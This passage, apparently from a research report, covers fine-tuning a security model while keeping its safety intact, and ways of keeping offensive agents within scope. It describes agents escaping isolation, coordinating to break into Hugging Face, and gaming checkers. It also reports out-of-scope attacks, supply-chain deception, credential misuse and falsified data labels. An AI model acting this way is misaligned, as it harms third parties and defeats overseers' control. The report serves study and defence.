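Here θ is the model's parameters, and θ_s is their values in the safe model before fine-tuning. P_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the answer y to the prompt x. E_f is an average over the new task's examples, such as authorised exploits, and E_s is an average over the safety examples the developer has, such as refusals. The expression −log P, called the loss, is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. The double bars denote distance, and the developer chooses the limits ε₁ and ε₂.

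A hypothetical case has one task prompt, which asks for an authorised exploit, and one harmful prompt, which the model should refuse. Training could produce any one of four versions of the model.

| Version | Chance of the right exploit (loss) | Chance of refusing harm (loss) | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10% (2.30) | 95% (0.05) | 0 |
| A | 25% (1.39) | 85% (0.16) | 1 |
| B | 50% (0.69) | 92% (0.08) | 4 |
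| C | 60% (0.51) | 40% (0.92) | 4 |

With no constraint, training picks C, which is best at exploits but refuses harmful requests less than half the time. A safety bound of 0.10 rules out A and C, so training picks B. A distance bound of 1 rules out B and C, so training picks A, which is less skilled than B and refuses less often. The distance bound does badly here because a small change to the parameters that refusals depend on can reduce refusals more than a large change to other parameters.

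Chen and colleagues prove that under a distance bound, the safety loss can grow by at most L × ε₂, where L measures how steeply the loss can change near the starting model. The guarantee is useful only if L is small, which a developer can't assume. In their experiments on Llama-2-7B, the distance bound preserved the earlier training well but limited learning of the new skill more than the safety bound did. The earlier training consisted of general instructions, not refusals, so this is only indirect evidence about safety.

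According to their theory, the safety bound reduces skill most when the safety and security datasets contain the same prompts with different answers. A standard safety dataset may well pair requests for exploits with refusals, while a security dataset pairs similar requests with exploits. A developer can reduce the conflict by removing such requests from the safety data, or by making the user's permission explicit in both datasets so that the prompts differ.

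Two related techniques did poorly in other studies. KL regularisation limits how much the model's outputs change on neutral prompts, without directly restricting its parameters. Riché and colleagues compared it with several methods, including inoculation prompting, in nine experiments that trained a wanted and an unwanted trait together. KL regularisation performed worst overall, even with the best setting chosen separately for each experiment. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a more selective limit on how far parameters can move, with a higher penalty for moving those that seem important to safety. It comes from continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

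The simplest way to limit side effects is to use a lower learning rate. Zhang and colleagues found that a learning rate ten times higher did much more damage to safety on most tasks. The higher rate also generally gave better results on the task itself, so a team that tunes its settings for skill alone will tend to pick the less safe rate.

### Rehearsing old behaviour

*Unforgotten Safety* treats refusal as an old task that the model forgets while learning a new one. Llama-2-7B was given safety training, then fine-tuned on maths, sentiment labelling or code with several continual-learning methods. The table shows the results for code, the task closest to security work. The last two columns come from a harder test in which 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

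| Method | Harmful requests answered | Code problems solved | Harmful requests answered, 10% harmful data | Harmless requests refused, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.4% | 20.7% | 86.9% | 0.9% |
| EWC | 8.7% | 8.5% | not tested | not tested |
| A-GEM | 0.4% | 20.7% | 6.8% | not tested |
| Learning without Forgetting | 4.3% | 18.9% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 18.9% | 1.7% | 16.1% |

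EWC preserved many refusals but lost more than half of the coding skill, much as the theory of distance bounds would suggest. A-GEM keeps a store of safety examples and alters any training step that would make the model worse on them. It worked well on clean data but less well when some of the data was harmful.

Learning without Forgetting needs no safety examples. It penalises changes in the model's internal activity on the new task's own prompts. On maths, it failed when harmful examples reached 20% of the training data, and the model answered 55.6% of harmful requests. A more basic problem for a security model is that, if the original model refuses to write exploits, preserving its reaction to those prompts also preserves the refusals that the developer wants to remove.

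Dark Experience Replay held up best. It stores harmful prompts along with the raw scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token, and trains the new model to reproduce those scores while it learns the task:

loss = task loss + λ × E[ ‖f_θ(x) − z‖² ]

Here x is a stored prompt, z the safe model's scores for it, f_θ(x) the scores of the model in training, and λ the weight given to safety. The scores carry more information than a written refusal because they also show how likely every alternative was under the safe model. On maths, the model answered only 4.8% of harmful requests even when 30% of the data was harmful. The method stored only 500 examples for the code task, and on maths, cutting the number from 250 to 50 raised the rate of harmful answers only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

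Its drawback is that it refused 16.1% of requests that sound harmful but aren't, which are often the kind a penetration tester makes. The store contained only harmful prompts paired with refusals, so adding legitimate security requests with helpful answers might reduce the problem. All the models in this study are old and have at most 7 billion parameters, so the ranking of the methods is more useful than the exact rates.

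### Confining the skill to removable parameters

A developer can also leave the general model as it is, put the security training into an adapter, and give the adapter only to vetted users. OpenAI applies the same principle to a whole model by keeping GPT-Red separate from its products. Separation completely protects the general model's other users, but not the water company's testers, who would be using the adapter and would be exposed to any side effects that came with it.

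*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, a method that separates sensitive knowledge from other knowledge starting in pretraining. GRAM adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. During pretraining, a batch of cybersecurity papers, for example, always updates the cybersecurity module but updates the rest of the network only some of the time. The developer can later switch modules on or off for each user.

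In a model with 800 million parameters, removing a GRAM module worked about as well as filtering that subject out of the data, and one training run replaced five. Fine-tuning on a small sample didn't easily bring the knowledge back. Ordinary adapters did about as well one at a time, but got worse when combined. GRAM's advantage was clearest when half of the training data had no subject labels. With a module removed, the model predicted text on that subject only as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering and for adapters. Once a module specialises, it seems to absorb much of the unlabelled material as well. An earlier version of the idea, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), was far less efficient. Its finished model predicted text only about as well as a filtered model a fifth of the way through training.

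GRAM isolates only what a model learns from cybersecurity papers, though. Removing a module would probably leave the hacking skill that comes from general programming, just as Moonshot's filtering left it in Kimi. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that such entangled skills may be impossible to separate. They measured only how well the models predict text, and they don't know whether the separation lasts through later training.

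Removable parameters can hold the unwanted behaviour instead of the skill. An inoculation adapter serves the same purpose as an inoculation prompt. Riché and colleagues first train it on the unwanted behaviour alone, then freeze it and attach it while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard it. Because the method uses no English prompt, it leaves fewer triggers that users could hit by accident. It also works for behaviour that a prompt can't draw out. Across the nine experiments, this approach gave the best trade-offs on average, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much. In a sports-advice test by Africa and Holmes, however, the adapter reduced misalignment under the English prompt in two of three models but erased the trait they wanted to keep.

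*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAFT, which applies gradient routing to reinforcement learning. GRAFT adds two sets of parameters to the model, one to keep and one to delete, and a monitor checks every attempt for cheating. If the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the set that the developer will delete. Otherwise it updates both. The monitor never affects the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for evading it.

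The main test used a number puzzle in which Qwen3-8B wrote both its answer and the code that checked the answer. The model could cheat in three ways, and the researchers deliberately gave it a monitor that recognised only one:

- With no countermeasure, the model cheated on most attempts.
- With a penalty for detected cheating, it gave up that trick and learned another, which it used on about 26% of attempts.
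- With GRAFT, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero after the deletion, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than before training, in a version that made cheating impossible.

Inoculation prompting reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than it did with GRAFT. In a variant where only half the prompts allowed cheating, the two methods did equally well.

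A hacking agent that tampers with the flag-checker is doing much the same thing as the model that rewrote its own test, so the reward-penalty result is a warning to anyone who plans to punish an agent for each shortcut they detect. A monitor for shortcuts in CTF training would also miss some, and GRAFT is the only method here designed for monitors that do. So far, its reinforcement-learning tests have used models of at most 8 billion parameters.

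### Screening and tracing the data

These methods all leave the training data largely unchanged, but a developer can also find and remove harmful examples. Filters that read the text can catch a phishing email, but they can't recognise an innocent-looking example that weakens refusals. Reddy and colleagues use gradients instead. In their earlier comparison of insecure code with harmful answers, they used them to trace bad behaviour to its likely source, and the same measurement can filter a dataset before training.

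The filter computes a compressed version of the gradient that each training example would produce in the last four blocks of a small network, then compares it with the gradients of known unsafe answers. The closer the match, the more the example should push a model towards answering unsafely. The team scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors, and removed the 20% with the closest matches. For comparison, they also had a language model read the examples and remove the 20% it judged least safe. They then trained three small models on each version of the dataset and attacked them with an automated method that searches for text to append to a harmful request.

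| Model | Attacks that worked, full data | After filtering by content | After filtering by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Filtering by gradient helped every model and mostly preserved its other abilities, although at least 30% of the attacks still worked. Filtering by content made almost no difference. The "up to 22%" reduction in the paper's summary is Qwen's relative drop, from 47.7% to 37%.

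This filter might remove the most useful records from security data. The examples it removed included a disproportionate number of failed program runs and simple coding tasks, and a hacking agent learns from failed commands. Tracing also needs examples of the behaviour to look for, so it is better at explaining a known fault than at finding a new one.

Screening training data is not a sufficient safeguard on its own. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once a developer adds clean, contrasting data.

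### A combination for a security model

For a security model, the evidence favours starting with training on the model's own successful attempts, including its reasoning, in response to requests that state the user has permission. This takes little extra effort and addresses emergent misalignment before it starts. During the same training, the developer should replay a few hundred of the original model's safe answers from subjects where its refusals have weakened, along with helpful answers to alarming but legitimate security requests. Replay preserved refusals with little loss of skill, whereas limits on the parameters reduced skill more and provided a weaker guarantee.

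The finished skill should be kept in an adapter or a separate model for vetted users. The case for this rests more on logic than on experiments, since training that never changes the general model can't harm it.

Inoculation is better suited to faults that the developer expects but can't remove, such as shortcuts to the flag. A developer who can monitor for some of those shortcuts should try GRAFT first, and use an English inoculation prompt only if nothing else is practical. Gradient filtering is worth adding when the data comes from many sources, provided someone checks what it discards.

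None of these studies tested the full combination of methods or trained a model on working exploits. Most of the evidence on refusals comes from small models, and most of that on conditional misalignment comes from supervised fine-tuning. A developer who combines these methods would still need to test the model on prompts that resemble its training data, with scope statements, terminal output and exploit code, because a model that passes on everyday questions is most likely to fail on those prompts.

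## Keeping an offensive agent within its authorised scope

Besides the agreed scope, a penetration tester works under written rules of engagement. These specify when the tester may attack the systems in scope, which techniques are allowed, whom to call if something breaks, how to handle personal data, and when to stop. The water company's rules might forbid anything that could overload the website during the day, and require a phone call within an hour if the testers find signs of a real intruder.

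Neither document covers everything. The contract wouldn't forbid testers from breaking into the firm that tested the same website last year and stealing its report, because no tester needs to be told. A tester who did this would lose the client and might go to prison. Written rules can stay short because testers have a lot to lose and can phone the client when they aren't sure.

### Why a reward for success works against scope

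A model trained only to capture flags has no such reasons to hold back. Suppose that a flag is worth 1 point, that the permitted route to it works with probability p, and that a forbidden route works with probability q. If nothing else affects the score, training favours the forbidden route whenever q is greater than p. The developer can deduct λ points for each violation it detects. If it detects a share d of them, the forbidden route still pays when

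q − λd > p

In an invented example of a hard task, the permitted route works 1% of the time, the forbidden route works 50% of the time, and the developer catches one violation in five. If the flag is worth 1 point, the penalty must exceed 2.45 points to make the forbidden route's expected reward lower than the permitted route's. On an easy task, where the permitted route works 60% of the time, the developer needs no penalty.

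The incentive to take a forbidden route is therefore strongest on tasks that the model can't solve honestly. If a task is impossible, giving up scores nothing, so any forbidden route with a positive expected score is worth trying. Raising the penalty for one trick can lead the model to adopt another. This happened in Ward and colleagues' number puzzles, where the monitor recognised only one trick and the model was penalised for it.

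### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a set of tests that came close to this worst case. The tests measured how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that the company never meant to release. OpenAI used ExploitGym, an exploit-writing test from academics at UC Berkeley and three other institutions (Willison, 2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some tasks may have no known solution.

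OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal system, and then found a way onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to ExploitGym. They broke into its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. In the following week, agents also took administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. Of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages during the incident, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

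The attack earned no points. Most of the agents already had the right flag, which they had worked out by cheating. But some had read online that the benchmark also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw, and they told the others. In many cases, agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the flag, to pass a check that OpenAI's version didn't include. Even when a developer designs a reward carefully, a model can still act on a wrong guess about it.

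Some of the agents understood that they had left their task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then added "Yet goal solution". Another paused after noting that its instructions covered the exploit target but not the real Hugging Face. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated the post as authorisation and carried on. Other agents called the activity unethical and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

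This is perhaps the most useful part of the account for a penetration tester. The agent that paused had read its scope correctly but did not know who could change it. At the water company, only a named person can add a system to the list, so another tester on the same job can't, however urgent the message.

Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI likewise found no malice, only a fixation on the test. The difference between malice and fixation helps explain the behaviour, but it matters little to a client whose payment processor has gone down.

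OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the incident, which is fair, since it can't repeat the July incident with a differently trained model. But one would expect such behaviour from a reward based only on results, regardless of how the model got them.

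### The safeguards that were off

These tests lacked several protections that OpenAI's customers get. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most the models could do. The tests also ran without the usual system prompts or auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run.

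OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate in hindsight, after improving the monitors' ability to catch this sort of behaviour.

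People also missed warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the shared system. The staff who handled the outage closed one known hole and rebuilt the system, which incidentally erased the messages, and testing resumed. The leaders of that response didn't know what the other team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

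OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it tightened the isolation and monitoring of its research systems. More of its scoring programs now assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and they give credit for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping safely. In the notation used above, stopping on an impossible task now earns a reward of s instead of zero, so the forbidden route is the better option only when q − λd is greater than s. This helps even when the developer detects few violations, a case where a larger penalty alone doesn't work well.

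The company is also building exercises that train models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them, and to stay within their original permissions after they come across a password or a new tool.

### The honeypot evaluation

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would do the same kind of thing again. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the team took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second copy of the flag, which the model is asked to find, outside the assigned target, in the systems that support the test. One of these decoys, or honeypots, imitates an internal store of software packages and holds confidential evaluation files along with the flag. Breaking into it is about as hard as solving one of the easier ExploitGym tasks.

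The decoy has no barrier or warning to keep the model away. OpenAI expects a well-behaved model to treat the equipment running the test as outside the test, even after repeated legitimate attempts have failed. The water company's contract relies on a similar unwritten understanding.

At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on a decoy in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3% of runs and ended nearly all the others with no flag, even though a much easier one was available. Lack of skill doesn't explain why it passed up the easier flag, because Astra is far better at hacking than Sol.

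OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test or to recreate the incident, though Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks. If OpenAI's account is right, what Astra learned from those penalties carried over to a situation it hadn't practised, which is a stronger result than a perfect score on a familiar exercise. OpenAI cautions that the test uses only two planted services in one unusual kind of task.

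In November, OpenAI reported results from a honeypot test for its specialised cyber models, which Riley describes. The table compares the two rounds.

| Round | Model | Runs with an out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|---|
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |
| November | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 5.51% |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% |
| November, with safety instructions | GPT-6 Cyber | 0% |

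GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of Sol, but the September and November rounds differed too much to show that security training made Sol ten times better behaved. In September, OpenAI chose the hardest tasks, ran the models at maximum effort and counted substantial attacks on decoys that took real work to breach. Riley says the November decoys were deliberately easy to compromise and that any attack on them counted as a violation. He doesn't give the effort setting or say how OpenAI chose the tasks. OpenAI had also revised some of its alignment tests in late September.

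Easier decoys and a stricter count should, if anything, raise the rate. Either something else about the November test lowered it, such as the tasks or the effort, or GPT-5.6-Cyber is better than Sol at staying within scope. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

Comparisons within a round are more reliable. Between GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, the rate fell by a factor of almost 80. But GPT-6 Cyber is built on Astra, which already left the decoys alone in September, so the improvement may come mostly from that general model. Only a comparison of Astra and GPT-6 Cyber under identical conditions could show whether the extra offensive training weakened Astra's restraint. Even if Astra scored perfectly, the loss would be small, since GPT-6 Cyber's rate of 0.07% is about one run in 1,400.

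The significance of the 0.07% also depends on what GPT-6 Cyber practised. OpenAI trained it to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorised, but Riley doesn't say whether the training included exercises like this one. OpenAI's September assurance that it hadn't trained for the test was about Astra. If GPT-6 Cyber did practise on decoys, its score shows that it learned to recognise them, but is weaker evidence of how it would behave on an unfamiliar network.

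The last row of the table agrees with OpenAI's investigation of the July incident, which found that using the ordinary ChatGPT system prompt and supporting software could cut a model's tendency to attack the test's infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Written rules evidently have a large effect, at least when they cover the situation.

### What a written scope leaves out

Often they don't. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more incidents, both at outside organisations that were testing its models.

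One was at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had told the models which simulated networks to attack and had named several systems as off limits. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, but didn't tell them what else they were allowed to do with it. AISI later identified 19 events in which models went beyond what it had intended. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another company. Sol opened accounts with real outside services, for example, and made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. There is no evidence that anyone connected to the server. AISI regards the missing instructions as a possible cause of the events.

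At Irregular, testers explicitly told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. The invented name of a target happened to match a real web address, so one model broke into a real website, apparently treating the site as part of the exercise. It also found and used credentials for the site.

This second failure has little to do with respect for limits, since the model attacked the target it had been given and a more careful one might have done the same. The remedy is a network that blocks every address except those on the list, and a person who checks the list. At the water company, the testing agent's connection should be unable to reach the payment processor, whatever the agent treats as in scope.

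AISI then built a test around gaps of this kind and ran it on Astra before release. It gave the model difficult security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every response, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install.

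The results, which appear in the system card, are much less flattering than the honeypot score:

| What the scope stated | Runs with out-of-scope attacks |
|---|---|
| Nothing about internet access | 60 of 499 (12.0%) |
| Internet access more explicitly ruled out | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |

In some runs, Astra invented identities and made useful contributions to an open-source project to win its developers' trust and get malicious code accepted. Yet in a subset of runs where violations were more likely, scope came up in its reasoning every time.

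Astra often asked the user for permission, as a human tester would. AISI found that it did so 81% of the time for certain actions. But 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of these cases its reasoning identified them as automated. Like the agent in July that accepted another agent's "GO", it sought authorisation and then accepted something that wasn't authorisation.

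Astra also often suspected that the environment was simulated, sometimes with good reason, and AISI doesn't yet know how far this affected Astra's choices. The result is less alarming if Astra attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their authorised scope. The Irregular incident shows how easily a model can make this mistake.

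Astra's zero on the honeypots and its 12% here are compatible. It has learned to leave a test's own infrastructure alone, but it is less reliable when the opportunity to overstep involves a third party's software project and the instructions don't mention the internet. Stating the scope more clearly takes little effort and cut violations by a factor of about 30, so anyone who deploys such an agent should write down even the limits a human tester would find obvious.

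### Obstacles inside and outside the scope

Some of OpenAI's other tests measure whether a model tries to get around a block. In one, the model runs into a barrier during office work, such as an access-denied message. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another, auto-review has just blocked a command. Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, and Astra never tried.

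These results are good for an office assistant, but they would cause problems in a penetration tester if they carried over completely. When the water company's website denies access to its administration page, the tester has to find out whether an attacker could get in anyway. A model that treated every such message as final would report that the site was secure without having tested it.

An offensive agent therefore has to take its limits from the authorised scope rather than from the obstacles it meets. It should try hard to break into a well-defended machine that is in scope, and leave an unprotected one alone if it is out of scope. Training a model either to back away from barriers in general or to defeat them in general would teach the wrong lesson. The honeypot evaluation is a better template for this training because it has a hard target that the agent should attack and an easier one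 that it shouldn't.

### Doing little damage

An agent can stay within its scope and still do harm. A tester who has found a way into the customer database can prove it by reading one record, without copying the whole table. A test that might crash the website can run at night or on a copy of the site. If the tester finds a password that opens a system the contract doesn't mention, they should report it and ask before using it. An agent trained to capture flags gets the same reward for a flag whether or not it takes this care.

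OpenAI's system card includes a test of similar habits in simulated workplace applications, such as email, messaging and sales software. The instructions are ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model should stop and get the user's approval.

| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
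|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaked | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disrupted | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Security weakened | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra did much better than Sol, and the policy made a large difference to Sol. But neither using Astra nor adding the policy eliminated data leaks, and the policy made no visible difference to Astra's leaks. A model may not stop to ask about a leak if it doesn't recognise the action as one. Data leaks are the most worrying result in the table for a security tester, whose work leads to the data that a client most wants to protect.

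Agents can also exceed their scope by using passwords and access keys they find. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour. Serious flags fell from 73 with Sol to 34 with Astra, but flags for searching for credentials became more common. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret key in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In a penetration test, the key would be a legitimate finding, but using it to read staff messages would probably need the client's permission.

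None of these tasks was a security test, so the rates can't predict how GPT-6 Cyber would treat a client's network. Developers could measure this more directly by putting the agent on a practice network with simulated customers and staff. They could record whether the website stayed up, how many records the agent opened beyond those it needed, and whether it called the contact named in the rules before going further. A program can measure all of these almost as easily as it checks a flag, so developers could use them in training as well as in tests. They would need to design the rewards carefully, because an agent that earns points for asking the contact could collect them by asking about everything.

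## Testing whether general dispositions have survived

A developer who trains a security model needs to know whether it still reports honestly, refuses to help with fraud and respects limits. The developer has to test for these dispositions both before and after the training, using the same tests, because a model that scores well afterward might have scored better before.

### Three versions of one model

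A sound design compares three versions of the model. The parent is the general model, left unchanged. The security model is the parent after its offensive training. The control is another copy of the parent that gets the same amount of training with the same settings, but on neutral material, such as ordinary programming tasks in a terminal.

The test includes a control because fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken refusals, as Qi and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on everyday questions and answers. In a hypothetical example, the parent helps with 4% of harmful requests, the control with 9% and the security model with 15%. Of the security model's 11-point rise over the parent, 5 points come from further training of any kind and 6 from the security material. A lower learning rate might remove the 5 points, but removing the other 6 would probably require changes to the data.

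The water company will use the finished model, so it cares only about the 11 points. The control helps the developer find the cause, but for a model as large as GPT-6 Cyber it would require a second large, expensive training run. A laboratory could run the control on a smaller model from the same family, though the result might not apply to the larger one.

All three versions need the same prompts, tools, reasoning effort, safeguards and judge, unlike the models in the two rounds of OpenAI's honeypot evaluation.

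### What to measure

Developers want a security model to differ from its parent in some ways, so they should write down the intended changes before testing.

| Measure | Intended change | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | More help with authorised attacks | More help with fraud, poisons or attacks on victims |
| Harmless requests refused | Fewer refusals of security work | More refusals on other subjects |
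| Honesty | None | Reports that invent results or leave out failed steps |
| Conduct in agentic work | Greater effort against targets in scope | Attacks outside the scope, or unnecessary damage |
| Prompts resembling the training data | None, apart from security skill | Bad answers that appear only in this format |

Harmful compliance and needless refusal belong in one scoring system, because a model can easily reduce one by increasing the other. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the system used at Scale AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. Graders rate the request before they read the response, since a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then rate the response by what the user would still have to supply to cause harm, so an explanation rates as less harmful than working code because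 the user still has to write the code. Graders score the whole conversation, so three partial answers that add up to a tool count as the tool. The team also writes four versions of each topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

These rules would need to change for a cyber-permissive model. Under them, providing a working scanner is a medium-severity failure if the request concerned the user's own code, but a critical one if it mentioned a specific target. Graders are no more lenient if the user claims to be a penetration tester. A vetted tester using GPT-6 Cyber, however, will often name a target, and the contract may cover it. Graders would also have to record whether the target is in the authorised scope.

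The parent model's score is a better baseline than a fixed pass mark because general models differ widely. Oathout and colleagues tested six models on 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts in September 2026. An open-weight model gave harmful answers to 44% of them, and the two best closed models did so for under 1%. A five-point rise would be modest for the open-weight model but would increase the closed models' rates more than sixfold.

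OpenAI used two simple tests of honesty on GPT-6 Astra. One counts misleading claims in the model's final message after a coding task, such as a report of checks it never ran. Sol made them four times as often as Astra at maximum effort. The other test removes the search tool and records whether the model discloses that it couldn't search. Sol failed ten times as often. A version for penetration-testing models could use a scanner that stops halfway with an error, and check whether the report states that half of the network went untested.

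Tests of agentic conduct should include honeypots, workplace tasks and messages from other agents. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as instructions to disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs, while Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. How an agent responds to such messages matters when several agents share a job. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, one agent resumed its attack after another posted "GO".

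Because misalignment can depend on a prompt's format, the developer should ask each question twice, once plainly and once surrounded by a scope statement and terminal output. Some models will do worse in the second format anyway, so the warning sign is a larger drop in the security model than in the parent and the control.

### How much the verdict can move

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if the developer runs it only once. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of everyday questions and answers. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines random details of training such as the order of the examples. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share each model carried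 out.

Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. The widest spread was among Llama models trained on the same data for the same time, which carried out between 73% and 82% of the 440 requests, depending on the random seed. A developer who trained one control model and one security model could therefore see a nine-point difference even if the security material had no effect, or miss a real effect of that size.

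Scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested the same model repeatedly, generally more after fine-tuning than before. The cause is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

The automatic judge recorded only whether a model complied. When a prompt asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at dinner, a Llama model produced a mild remark about the economy and a Mistral model produced a stream of abuse, and the judge counted both as compliance. In security, a judge like this would count an exploit that doesn't run the same as one that does, while a rating like Scale AI's would treat the broken exploit as less serious.

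In one of the experiments, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, and it ended up much less harmful than when it was trained on answers written by people. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from unfamiliar content or formatting rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning. If the control's data is more familiar to the model than the security data, evaluators may mistake an effect of novelty for an effect of hacking.

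The nine-point figure comes from two small models, neither trained on security material, so it doesn't predict the figure for a frontier model. The practical lesson is to train several copies of each version, test each copy several times and publish the spread. A laboratory that can afford only one large training run can still repeat the tests, but it won't know how much of a small difference came from the random seed.

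### Counting rare failures

Some of the most serious failures, such as an attack on a system outside the scope, may be too rare for an ordinary test to find. If a model fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

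A hundred clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 4,700 runs.

GPT-6 Cyber attacked a honeypot in 0.07% of runs. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one attack in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.9993^1000, or about 50%. If two laboratories each tested the model 1,000 times, one could report an attack and the other none.

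Detecting a change takes far more runs. Suppose the parent model breaches its scope in 0.07% of runs and security training doubles the rate to 0.14%. The developer would need about 34,000 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

These figures assume independent runs, but runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If there are m runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, then n runs are worth only about

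n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 tasks, 100 runs of each and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 275. Even if all of them are clean, the upper bound is then about 1.1%, not 0.1%. Adding new tasks is therefore more useful than repeating old ones.

The system card for Astra describes a failure that a small test would probably miss. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 100 runs would have found nothing about 84% of the time. Apollo ran Sol only 100 times, but that was enough to reveal the problem because Sol falsified labels in 36 of those runs.

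Cost limits how many of these tests developers can run. The median run on AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168, so 3,000 runs would cost around half a million dollars. Developers need cheaper tests to find rare failures.

### Replaying past work

Deployment simulation is one such test. Before releasing a new model, the developer has it redo parts of real past tasks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks, chosen from those whose files it could reconstruct. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, then had Astra and Sol each write a new final turn. Another language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a rebuilt copy of the files.

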